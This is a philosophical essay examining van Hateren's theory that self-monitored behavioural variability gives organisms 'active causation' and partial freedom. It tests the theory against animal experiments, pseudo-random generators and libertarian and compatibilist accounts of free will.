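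Other researchers have tried to separate spontaneity from lasting differences between flies. In a T-shaped maze with one bright arm and one dark arm, about 70% of fruit flies walk into the light. If every fly chose at random with the same odds, about 70% of the flies that first chose the dark would choose the light on a second test. If every fly had a fixed preference, those flies would all choose the dark again. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, retested the flies that had chosen the light and those that had chosen the dark, and concluded that individuality and spontaneity both contribute to the choice.

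*Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* compared 153 male flies reared with spiders and 143 reared without them. The flies reared with spiders differed more from one another in how much they favoured left or right turns (0.11 against 0.08 on a measure of spread). This does not clearly support van Hateren's view that organisms vary more when conditions are bad, because his theory of behaviour concerns variation within one animal. A fly that strongly favours left turns is more predictable than one with no preference.

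### Actions and responses

In a 2009 *Nature* essay, the neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg argued that animals initiate behaviour themselves. Information Philosopher, a website on free will, quotes much of the essay. Heisenberg regards the tumbles of *E. coli* as randomly generated action because they do not depend on outside stimuli. He suggests that animal brains similarly activate, discard and rearrange options in a kind of random walk while evaluating their likely consequences. He admits that biologists have hardly investigated how this happens. He cites his laboratory's finding that flies can solve problems that no fly has met before. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, he concludes that self-initiated action is compatible with physics.

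*E. coli* is a weaker example than Heisenberg suggests, because its surroundings affect how often it tumbles. And if randomness without a trigger were enough for action, a radium atom would act when it decayed. A tumble is a better candidate for action than that decay only because it is part of a process that carries the cell towards food.

Brembs, a co-author of Maye's, adds an argument from evolution. When a fish senses a sudden change of pressure on one side, it darts away from that side. The tentacled snake exploits this by feinting with the rear part of its body, so that the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches are harder to trick because they flee from a puff of air at an angle that varies from one escape to the next. Brembs concludes that predictability can never be a stable strategy. "Never" is too strong, since fish still have the reflex, presumably because it works against most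 predators. His weaker claim, that brains control how variable behaviour is, has good support, including the work on rats and songbirds.

Brembs calls a behaviour an action rather than a response if nobody can find a stimulus that triggers it, or if its timing or strength varies too widely for "response" to be a useful word. He holds that an animal is the agent of a behaviour as long as no sufficient cause comes from outside the animal. The toy car, once it is running, and the frog's heart both meet this condition, so it cannot be enough for agency. In a blog post, *All brains possess free will because there is no design in biology*, Brembs (2013) writes that a brain needs only some source of variability, "with or without quantum effects".

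Brembs gives a more helpful account of why untriggered behaviour is useful. In one experiment, a beam of heat warms a tethered fly whenever it tries to turn left. The fly can discover this only by turning unprompted and registering what happens. It then has to distinguish the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway.

Hoverflies show a basic form of this ability. A walking hoverfly turns with a striped wall when the wall moves, but does not react when its own turning makes the wall sweep across its view. The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt rotated some hoverflies' heads by 180° and glued them in place, which reversed the motion the flies saw. These flies ran in circles whenever they started to walk, so they evidently expected their own turning to produce a particular kind of motion.

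This is a better reason to say that a system originates its behaviour than the lack of a trigger is. Van Hateren's basic loop lacks this ability. If an organism's prospects improve because the weather has changed, its estimate of them rises and it varies less, just as it would if its own behaviour had caused the improvement.

### Learning to vary

Animals can also learn how variable to be. *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2010) reviews experiments that rewarded animals for being unpredictable. In one from 1985, pigeons pecked a left or a right key eight times in each trial and got food only if the sequence differed from each of the previous five. There are 256 possible sequences, so a pigeon pecking at random would succeed about 98% of the time. The pigeons varied their sequences a great deal and got food in most trials. In a control phase, they got food in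 the same pattern of trials whatever they pecked, and they tended to keep pecking one key. Occasionally missing food therefore cannot explain why they varied so much when variation was rewarded.

Rats can learn different degrees of variability. In a 2002 experiment, they made three responses in a row using two levers and a key, which allowed 27 sequences. One group got food only for sequences that made up at most 3.7% of its recent ones, which is about how often each sequence would occur by chance. For other groups, the limits were 5.5%, 7.4% and 37%. Rats with stricter limits varied their sequences more.

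When the experimenters then made rewards rarer, the rats that had varied least varied more, but those that had varied most varied less. In van Hateren's model, a fall in an organism's prospects always increases its variability. If rarer food lowered the rats' estimates of how they were doing, the drop in variability does not fit the model unless what the rats had learned was masking the effect.

Neuringer and Jensen think that the animals' variability comes from a random process in the brain. Alternatively, the animals might remember their recent sequences and avoid them. To test this, experimenters made rats wait between presses. Rats that had to repeat the sequence left, left, right, right made more mistakes as the wait grew from 0.1 to 20 seconds, whereas rats that had to vary their sequences did better. Alcohol also impaired repetition but not variation. Both results suggest that varying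 does not depend on memory in the way repeating does.

However, no test can prove that a sequence is random. The digits of π look random, although a simple procedure generates them. Neuringer and Jensen mention this. They also mention that people have learned to produce sequences that resemble the output of the type of formula the toy car uses.

Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, doubt that the animals learn variability itself. When a pigeon gets food for a sequence, it becomes more likely to repeat that sequence. But repeating it earns no food for the next five trials, so the sequence weakens, while others the pigeon has not tried lately can still earn food. The pigeon may therefore keep varying even though the rewards only strengthen particular sequences. One piece of evidence is that animals tend to repeat themselves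 more when a possible reward is close, even when they have to vary to get it, whereas they perform most behaviors learned for a reward better as the reward approaches.

Both explanations fit the results of the pigeons' control phase, and it is not clear which is right. If Nergaard and Holth are right, the animals need no special random process. Either way, the experiments show that consequences affect how much an animal varies its behavior, but they don't show that the animal estimates its overall fitness.

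Neuringer and Jensen also investigated what makes behaviour look voluntary. They showed people dots that moved in one of three directions, each standing for a gamble, and changed colour when the gamble paid off. Computer programs controlled the dots, choosing each gamble with a probability proportional to the number of rewards that gamble had paid, raised to a power *s*. With *s* = 1, a program that had received 50, 30 and 20 rewards from the three gambles would choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With *s* = 0.4, it would choose them about 40%, 33% and 28% of the time, so its choices would be less predictable.

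People watched six of these programs in six games with different chances of reward and rated from 0 to 100 how well each one represented a person's voluntary choices. The program with *s* = 1 got the highest ratings. Other people, who were told that some of the dots showed real human choices, most often identified this program as human.

Further experiments tested other explanations. People gave lower ratings to a program that always had the location of the next reward, even though it won more often, and to one that chose the gambles in the right proportions but in a fixed, repeating order. When the experimenters hid the rewards, people gave the highest ratings to the least predictable programs. So behaviour seems voluntary to people when it is somewhat unpredictable and makes sense given its results.

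Neuringer and Jensen acknowledge that people could agree about what voluntary behaviour looks like even if it did not exist, just as they agree about what Santa Claus looks like. The program that people found most convincing used only a record of its rewards and a source of random numbers.

### Active causation

Van Hateren claims that self-monitoring gives organisms real spontaneity. He holds that deterministic causes cannot originate anything, because a system subject to them passively follows influences, like a clock. Pure chance does start new chains of causes, but they are not directed at a goal, so they do not amount to action. He argues that in a self-monitoring loop, randomness makes new beginnings possible, and the fitness estimate turns the resulting series of changes into the pursuit of a goal. He calls this active causation.

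The two ingredients combine by multiplication. In his model, each change is

$$\Delta = \lambda(\hat f) \times z$$

Here λ is the spread set by the fitness estimate, and *z* is a random number from a bell curve with a spread of 1. If the spread is 12 and the random number is 0.5, the change is 12 × 0.5 = 6, and it makes no sense to ask how many of the 6 units are due to the estimate. That question would have an answer if the two contributions were added, with 10 units coming from the estimate and 1 from chance. Van Hateren adds that each change is almost entirely random, but that the small nonrandom part accumulates over many passes through the loop, as the rising likelihood ratios are meant to show.

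Two things that are not active can become active when combined, just as two scissor blades can cut paper together although neither can alone. But combining them does not create a new kind of causation. A rectangle's area is its length multiplied by its width, so it cannot be divided into a part due to each, yet nothing else produces it.

Randomness that depends on the state of a system is also common in physics, where it is called multiplicative noise. For example, if someone scatters sand on a metal plate and draws a violin bow along the edge, the grains make large hops where the plate vibrates strongly and hardly move along certain lines where it is still. A grain's position determines the spread of its next hop, which takes it to a new position, and the sand gradually collects along the still lines. Each grain's position depends on its whole history of random hops, which is also how van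 Hateren describes heredity in his loop, but no one thinks that the grains are active.

Van Hateren could reply that the plate controls the grains from outside, but in a lump of radioactive material the control is inside. Suppose each atom has a 1% chance of decaying in the next hour. With a million atoms, the number of decays has a spread of about 100. With 10,000 atoms left, the spread is about 10, and the number left depends on earlier random decays. The average number of decays also changes, but the randomness still depends on the lump's own state and history.

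The remaining difference is that in an organism, an estimate of fitness controls the spread. Van Hateren uses "active" only for loops with such an estimate, so he can exclude both the sand and the lump. This difference is real, but it concerns whether the organism has a goal. If "active causation" is just ordinary state-dependent noise controlled by something that gives an organism a goal, it cannot also be evidence that the organism has one.

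### Replacing the noise

The other half of van Hateren's argument is that only randomness can originate anything. One can test this by replacing the randomness with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed formula whose output looks random. A very small one multiplies a number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, repeating after 16 steps. Practical generators use far larger numbers and pass demanding statistical tests.

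Suppose an engineer could replace the noise in an organism with a good generator of this kind and let the fitness estimate scale the generator's output as it had scaled the noise. The organism would still vary more when it was doing badly and keep what worked. It would have as many offspring on average, and its likelihood ratios would rise in the same way. But nothing in the loop would be random, because the generator's starting number and the organism's circumstances would together determine every change the organism made.

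Van Hateren ran his simulations in the programming language R, whose standard random numbers come from a deterministic formula. Unless he used a different source, the simulated lineages he presents as examples of active causation probably contained no real randomness. He could reply that the formula only stood in for the real randomness in organisms, but the results did not depend on real randomness.

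Van Hateren has to say whether the altered organism originates its behaviour. If it does, deterministic causes can originate behaviour after all. If it does not, two organisms could behave alike in every statistical respect, yet only one of them would be active. Natural selection could not then favour active causation over the imitation, because both organisms would be equally successful.

Van Hateren writes that his model makes no assumptions about the source or nature of the randomness, which suggests that the altered organism would count as active. But he also considers the objection that if randomness is only apparent, then so is the freedom it provides. He does not reject that inference. He argues instead that randomness is probably real, because quantum events appear truly random and nobody knows whether current physical theories hold beyond the range in which physicists have tested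 them. He adds that even in Newton's physics, a being that knew everything except the position of one electron would lose track of events within a tiny fraction of a second.

He also argues that nonlinear systems can amplify microscopic fluctuations, so the fluctuations don't always average out before they can affect something as large as an animal. In the toy car, a small difference in *x* roughly doubles each second on average, so a disturbance of one part in a trillion could change the car's turns after about 40 seconds. Brembs thinks brains amplify small fluctuations in a similar way, but says nobody knows how much of the effect comes from quantum events rather than thermal noise.

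These replies make it plausible that real organisms are not fully deterministic, though some interpretations of quantum theory are deterministic. The electron example shows only that prediction would fail, since everything in Newton's physics still has a cause. Amplification can let quantum randomness affect behaviour, but it cannot make a deterministic process random. None of the replies gives a reason to think the altered organism is less of an agent.

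If physicists discovered that quantum events had hidden deterministic causes, animals would behave just as they do now, but on van Hateren's strict view of origination, no animal would ever have originated anything. He could avoid this by saying that an organism originates a change if the variation arises inside it and its own loop controls the amount of variation. A deterministic organism could meet that condition, though, so he would have to give up his claim that no combination of cogwheels can be a source of agency.

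## Partial freedom

Van Hateren also relies on randomness to argue that organisms have some freedom. In his paper on active causation, he describes their behaviour as neither fully determined nor random, because it is unpredictable and yet partly under the organism's own control. The organism controls how widely its behaviour varies, and this variation grows as its estimated fitness falls. Since the estimate arises inside the organism, he concludes that the organism itself partly determines what it does.

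He uses a dictionary definition of "freedom", the power of self-determination, but leaves out its mental and spiritual connotations. The remaining meaning is mostly negative: no determined chain of causes dictates the behaviour, and it isn't merely arbitrary. Even a plant could be free in this sense, since his broad notion of behaviour includes changes in organisms that cannot move.

Van Hateren's account of free will is a separate and more speculative claim. In the same paper, he conjectures that free will arises when active causation is combined with consciousness, and he later reserved the term for rational agency that uses symbols such as words. Partial freedom does not require consciousness. In a 2016 commentary, he argued that insects have an advanced form of agency but presumably lack the social bonding that subjective experience may require. The inability of bacteria to deliberate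 is therefore not an objection to partial freedom. However, partial freedom in bacteria would not by itself be evidence for his theory of free will.

### Two demands on free will

Philosophers have usually held that a free person must be able to do otherwise and must be the source of what she does. In John Locke's example, a man in a locked room is enjoying a conversation and doesn't know that the door is locked. He can't leave, but he stays because he wants to, so he meets only the second condition. A man whose hand trembles meets only the first. His hand could have jerked left instead of right, but he isn't the source of either movement in the relevant sense.

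Determinism seems to threaten both demands. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, defines determinism, following Peter van Inwagen, as the view that there is exactly one physically possible future at any instant. Van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, and since neither of those is up to us, our actions aren't either.

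Compatibilists think free will can exist even if determinism is true. On a traditional compatibilist view, a woman who orders tea in a café could have had coffee, because she would have got it if she had asked. She is also the source of her order, because it came from her own taste for tea. Incompatibilists reply that in a deterministic world she could not have asked, given how things stood, and that the causes of her taste go back to before her birth. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe people have free will, so they hold that some actions are undetermined.

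Van Hateren's partial freedom resembles the libertarian kind because it requires that the behaviour not be determined, so he faces a similar difficulty. According to *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, libertarians think determinism would deprive us of a crucial sort of control, but they have found it hard to explain how indeterminism supports that control. Van Inwagen, who believes in free will, despaired of finding an explanation.

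### Chance proposes and the agent selects

One way to give chance a harmless role is to confine it to an early stage of a decision. William James suggested this in 1884. In the version Daniel Dennett worked out in 1978, chance affects which considerations come to mind. The agent dismisses those that seem irrelevant, and the rest lead to a decision through ordinary reasoning. Dennett, a compatibilist, offered the model as something libertarians could reasonably want. Alfred Mele later developed a similar proposal, also without committing himself to libertarianism.

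Suppose a woman is choosing a restaurant for her father's birthday. Ten are possible, but only four come to mind, and chance determines which. She then picks the best of them. If she went through this many times from the same starting point, she would pick the best of the ten 40% of the time, one of the best three 83% of the time, and never one of the worst three. Several outcomes are possible, and her own judgement explains each of them, given the four restaurants she thought of.

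The weakness of such two-stage models is that once the four restaurants have come to mind, only one decision is possible. Whether she could have chosen differently depends on what occurs to her, which isn't up to her.

Van Hateren took inspiration from two-stage models but thinks they produce only passive causation, because the amount of randomness in them does not depend on an estimate of the agent's own fitness. His basic loop also reverses the order of events in those models. The organism first makes a random change, and its fitness estimate then affects how much it changes next. Because chance, not selection, comes immediately before the behaviour, an organism with the basic loop has less control on any single occasion than the woman choosing a restaurant. Van Hateren's simulated organisms with planning come closer to her level of control.

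His criticism also does not apply to every two-stage model. Potter and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell, who co-wrote the chapter on chance and control, describe a way for brains to adjust the randomness of the first stage. When an animal's actions are not achieving its goals, cells in the brainstem can release norepinephrine in the cortex. This lets noise push networks of nerve cells out of the states they had favoured, so the animal considers a wider range of options. Similarly, if the woman disliked all four restaurants, she might let her mind wander further.

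This combines self-monitoring with selection. It improves on a two-stage model with a fixed amount of randomness, and it gives some of the detail about how a brain could work that Hills (2019) complains is missing from discussions of free will. But the improvement is in the supply of options. The woman's choice is still hers because she compares the options and picks one, which the basic loop does not do.

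### The replay test

The luck objection is that an undetermined action is a matter of chance, so the agent does not control it. In van Inwagen's version, Jane has good reasons to go on holiday to either Hawaii or Colorado, and chooses Hawaii. Suppose God repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state a minute before her choice and lets it run again. Jane might choose Hawaii in 57% of the replays and Colorado in the rest. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who had watched 726 replays would conclude that the outcome of the next one was simply due to chance.

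The same test can be applied to an organism from van Hateren's model. Suppose its estimated fitness is 0.2, which gives its behaviour a spread of 3. In 1,000 replays of a single change, about 317 of the changes will be larger than 3 units, half of them upwards and half downwards. If its estimate had been 1.7, giving a spread of 0.5, a change that large would have occurred about twice in a billion replays. So the estimate affects what the organism is likely to do by setting the spread of its changes. But chance determines which change occurs, and an organism that moved up by 4 units was just as likely to move down by 4.

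Neil Levy makes a similar point about people. In his example, Jane's reasons explain why she is choosing between Hawaii and Colorado and not considering a holiday in Afghanistan, but they do not explain why she chooses Hawaii over Colorado.

Indeterminism may not remove the constraint that worries incompatibilists. Goff argues in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* that physics constrains us just as much if it fixes the probabilities of our actions as if it fixes the actions themselves. On his view, if it is really up to him whether he waters his dragon tree, physics can't fix how likely he is to water it. Van Hateren could reply that the organism's own estimate helps to set the probabilities. But that estimate depends on the organism's chemistry and surroundings, and the organism has no further power to accept or reject the resulting probabilities.

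Potter and Mitchell reject the assumption that Jane's decision has a fixed probability before she deliberates. In their view, she has to work out how much each consideration matters to her, and her brain does not contain ready-made odds for every situation she might meet. This may be true of people, but it isn't true of the organisms in van Hateren's model, because the formula gives an exact probability for every range of changes as soon as an organism's estimate is fixed.

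Potter and Mitchell also deny that stray random events trigger our decisions. They regard noise as a constant background in the brain, which the agent has to keep under control while evidence builds up for one option or another. In van Hateren's loop, by contrast, the organism would not change at all without noise, so the luck objection is stronger against the loop than against Potter and Mitchell's account of Jane.

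### Control over many steps

Van Hateren answers that the estimate's small effects add up, so one should not look for control in a single step. In 2014 he wrote that the organism itself drives its behaviour over many passes through the loop. In his 2019 theory of consciousness, he again stresses that the estimate takes effect slowly, and he calls the result "an inseparable mixture of determinate and indeterminate factors".

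Testing this answer requires replaying many steps instead of one. Suppose a machine has ten settings, of which only A and B are good. It stays at a good setting once it finds one, and otherwise jumps at random to one of the other nine. If it starts from a bad setting and makes up to 20 jumps, it will find a good setting in about 993 of 1,000 replays. Van Hateren is right that a series of random steps can have a reliable result, and that the machine's performance estimate helps explain that result.

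But the machine ends up in A in about half the replays and in B in the other half, and nothing about it explains which. It controls whether it reaches a good setting, which it does in nearly all the replays, but not whether that setting is A or B. So the machine has open alternatives where it lacks control, whereas libertarians want Jane to have both control and open alternatives in the same choice.

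In an intermediate case, A is better than B and the machine sometimes leaves both. After a long run, it might be in A in 70% of the replays and in B in most of the others. The estimate would then favour A without guaranteeing it. This is a kind of control, like the control someone has over a die by loading it, and it is the most plausible sense in which van Hateren's organisms partially control something that remains open. However, the alternative becomes less likely as the control improves. At 99%, the machine would have almost complete control over reaching A because it would rarely be anywhere else.

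A person can leave a choice to chance without losing control. A shopper who wants a tin of tomato soup has a reason to take one, but no reason to prefer any particular tin on the shelf. Potter and Mitchell think that noise in the brain often settles such choices. They apply this to Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people moved a hand whenever they felt the urge. A slow rise in electrical activity, called the readiness potential, began several hundred milliseconds before people reported the urge. Some writers took this as evidence that the brain decides before the person does. Potter and Mitchell suggest that people had decided to take part and then let noise build up until it triggered a movement. As support, they cite a 2019 experiment that found no readiness potential when people cared about the result.

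If that is right, people sometimes use randomness much as the machine uses it to end up in A or B. But in these cases nothing depends on the choice, and nobody would use them as the main evidence for free will.

For choices that matter, the philosophers Storrs McCall and E. J. Lowe also appeal to a process that takes time. Jane thinks about every feature of the two holidays, decides how much weight to give each one, and can explain why. They say her choice is controlled and rational even though it could go the other way in a replay, because she might weigh the features slightly differently. Levy replies in *Bad luck once again* that nothing but chance explains the choice itself, whether one treats it as an event or a process.

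Potter and Mitchell side with McCall and Lowe, because the weights Jane has settled on by the end do explain her choice. But if the weights differ between replays only because of noise, chance is also part of why she arrived at these weights and not others. Jane still has an advantage over van Hateren's organisms. At every stage, she is considering something that counts for or against a holiday, whereas a low estimate doesn't count in favour of any particular change.

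It is also unclear what the chance in Jane's deliberation contributes. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* objects that, on Potter and Mitchell's own account, agents have control only when they constrain the indeterminism, and that Potter and Mitchell do not show why an open future would make anyone more responsible. Van Hateren can better answer part of this objection, because randomness helps his organisms find behaviour that works. But a pseudo-random generator would help them just as much, so the benefit does not require an open future.

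### Torn between two reasons

The libertarian Robert Kane thinks chance can decide an action without making it any less the agent's own. In his best-known example, a businesswoman is on her way to an important meeting when she sees a man attacking someone in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. Kane supposes that this conflict creates noise in her brain, which leaves her action undetermined. She is trying to make both choices at once. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she already had.

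Kane compares her to a man who angrily brings his arm down on a glass table. Whether the glass breaks may be a matter of chance. If it does, the man can't excuse himself by saying it was luck, because he was trying to break it.

As Potter and Mitchell report, Kane also thinks that people can treat such choices as experiments in what to value and take responsibility for them. Helping made sense given the businesswoman's past, though her past did not require it, and she can now stand by her choice. Kane accepts that she could not guarantee in advance which choice she would make, but he denies that free will requires that sort of control.

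This is a good reason to hold her responsible whether she stops or walks on, but it explains less convincingly how *she* decides between the two, since chance still determines which of her efforts succeeds.

Kane's reply does not apply to van Hateren's loop, because an organism that might move up or down by 3 units is not trying to do both and has no reason for either. It does tend to keep a change that raises its estimate, which is slightly like standing by a choice. But it keeps the change only because of the result, whereas the businesswoman can stand by her decision to help even if she loses the job over it and the victim gets hurt anyway.

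### Freedom without indeterminism

Many compatibilists think that the important question is what kind of control someone has, and that this control need not involve chance. For Frankfurt, a free person acts on the desires she wants to act on. Someone addicted to a drug may want to take it but also hate the addiction and want his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. If he takes the drug, he is not free in this sense, because he acts on a desire he does not want to act on. Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it a wanton, and he thinks that non-human animals and small children are wantons.

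A self-monitoring system registers how well it is doing, but it has no attitude to its own motives. Adding a second loop to monitor the first would not by itself make the system want anything. The rats described earlier seem to have something like this second loop, because a slower process adjusts how strongly they respond to recent failures. If the heating controller's owner added a device that changed how the running score worked whenever the neighbours complained, the controller would still not care which score it followed.

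John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that moral responsibility depends partly on whether the process that actually produces an action would respond to good reasons to do something else. A woman who cycles to work would take the train if the roads were icy and stay at home if her daughter were ill. Someone with a severe compulsion to wash his hands might keep washing even if his skin were bleeding. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own and able to recognise some moral reasons.

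The variability loop responds to changes in circumstances only by changing how variable behaviour is. If the woman relied on it alone, then ice, a sick child and a flat tyre would all lower her estimate and make her behaviour more variable. She might eventually take the train, but she might first try cycling by another road or wearing a different coat. The loop does not connect a reason with the particular action that the reason favours. It also cannot recognise moral reasons, though van Hateren doesn't claim that simple organisms are morally responsible.

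On both accounts, a system that followed fixed rules could in principle be free, and replacing some of the rules with controlled chance would not in itself make it freer. Adlam and colleagues are similarly neutral about agency. They allow that an agent might choose partly at random, for instance by picking better options more often, as long as the choice isn't so random as to be useless.

Compatibilists cannot ignore chance, because the world may not be deterministic. McKenna (2025) argues that they face the luck problem too, and that responsiveness to reasons does not solve it. Suppose the cyclist notices the ice and takes the train in 90% of replays, but in the other 10% noise in her brain leads her to cycle anyway. If she cycles this time, her general responsiveness does not explain why.

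### Settling what is left open

The philosopher Helen Steward considers openness central to agency and thinks many animals besides humans have it. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, she uses the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus's distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve, because it must dissolve when dropped into water. A person has a two-way power to raise her arm, because she can raise it or not in exactly the same conditions. Steward counts only things with two-way powers as agents, so she excludes cars, chemicals and green plants.

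An animal can have a two-way power without choosing between elaborate plans. Instinct may set its general goals but leave it to settle when, where and how to pursue them. A cow isn't free to give up grazing, but it may settle when to cross the field and by what route. Steward also counts some things people do without intending to, such as absent-mindedly scratching an itch, as exercises of this power.

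Very simple creatures are a harder case. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, discusses the paramecium, which Burge counts as an agent. Researchers in the 1920s found that its swimming direction depends on a fairly small number of factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. Steward would not be surprised if a manageable number of such factors predicted its movements almost completely. In that case, the paramecium would have nothing left to settle and would belong with robots and self-driving cars.

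*E. coli* does not fit that description, because its runs vary in length even in a uniform liquid. But unpredictability alone would not satisfy Steward. She needs results that are neither determined nor due to chance, and she acknowledges that explaining how this is possible takes much more work.

The replay test suggests that van Hateren's active causation doesn't give her what she needs, though it may seem to, since he describes it as lying midway between the deterministic and the random. The organism's state determines the spread and chance determines the rest, which leaves nothing for the organism to settle. The organism also has no two-way power over its variability. When its estimate is low, it can't help varying more, just as copper sulphate can't help dissolving in water.

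The same test also creates a difficulty for Steward. If the cow crosses the field in 600 of 1,000 replays and stays put in the rest, it isn't obvious what makes this the cow's doing and not chance. Steward can answer that the animal's action itself settles whether it crosses, so we shouldn't expect anything earlier to have settled it. That may be true, but it gives no way to distinguish a cow from a machine that produces the same 600 crossings with a random number generator.

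Some libertarians make the difficulty worse by requiring that a person could have chosen differently right up to the moment of decision. On this view, if Jane has finished deliberating and strongly favours Hawaii, she could still suddenly choose Colorado against her own judgement. Potter and Mitchell think such a power would be a liability. They say she can still put off the decision, think again and change her mind, all of which take time. Steward's two-way powers likewise require only that an agent be able to hold back.

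### A little freedom or a precondition

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that some of the relevant abilities come in degrees. Steward thinks that a dog, which can chase a stick or stop to urinate, has more freedom than a spider, though the spider may still be able to choose where to build its web. Babcock and McShea, who do not think determinism would undermine agency, measure an organism's degree of agency by the number and depth of the fields nested inside it. Potter points out that we judge people in a similar way, since we think someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed his family has less control over what he does than someone who steals it for fun.

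It is unclear what van Hateren's partial freedom measures. If it measures the range of things an organism might do, then an organism with an estimated fitness of 0.2 is six times as free as one with an estimate of 1.7, because its spread is six times as large. Organisms would then be freest when they were close to death, whereas we judge that the bread thief's desperation makes him less free.

If freedom is measured by control, an organism is freer when chance affects its behaviour less. A system that always followed a fixed rule would then be the freest, but van Hateren denies that such a system has any freedom. He could say that freedom requires both range and control, but he would then need to explain how to combine them, since increasing one can reduce the other.

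A more useful scale would measure how many differences in its situation a system can respond to, and how precisely. On this scale, the homeostat ranks above a thermostat because it can replace a connection that has stopped working. Both rank far below a dog, which can respond differently to a stick, a stranger and a full bladder. Controlled randomness raises a system on this scale only when it helps the system discover something its existing rules do not provide. Most of the improvement from bacteria to dogs comes from perception, memory and learning.

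Steward regards the powers of animals as an underpinning of free will, not as free will itself. This also seems the right way to think of the variability loop. Making the loop more sensitive, or giving it a wider range of random changes, would not give an organism the further abilities to recognise a reason or to care which of its desires it acted on.

Gradual evolution can produce abilities that the earliest stages lacked. Birds' wings, for example, evolved from the forelimbs of dinosaurs that could not fly at all. So even if free will evolved gradually, and there was no first free animal, the earliest animals in that process need not have had even a little of it.

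The loop may not be strictly necessary even as a precondition. Compatibilist accounts do not require chance, and a mind could get varied ideas from a deterministic process. Carstensen argues that if human decisions do involve noise, we must either deny that such agents have free will or accept some randomness as a normal part of it. Randomness is easier to accept in coming up with ideas than in choosing between them. Someone whose first four ideas are all bad is better off if her mind produces a fifth, and she loses no control because she can still reject it.
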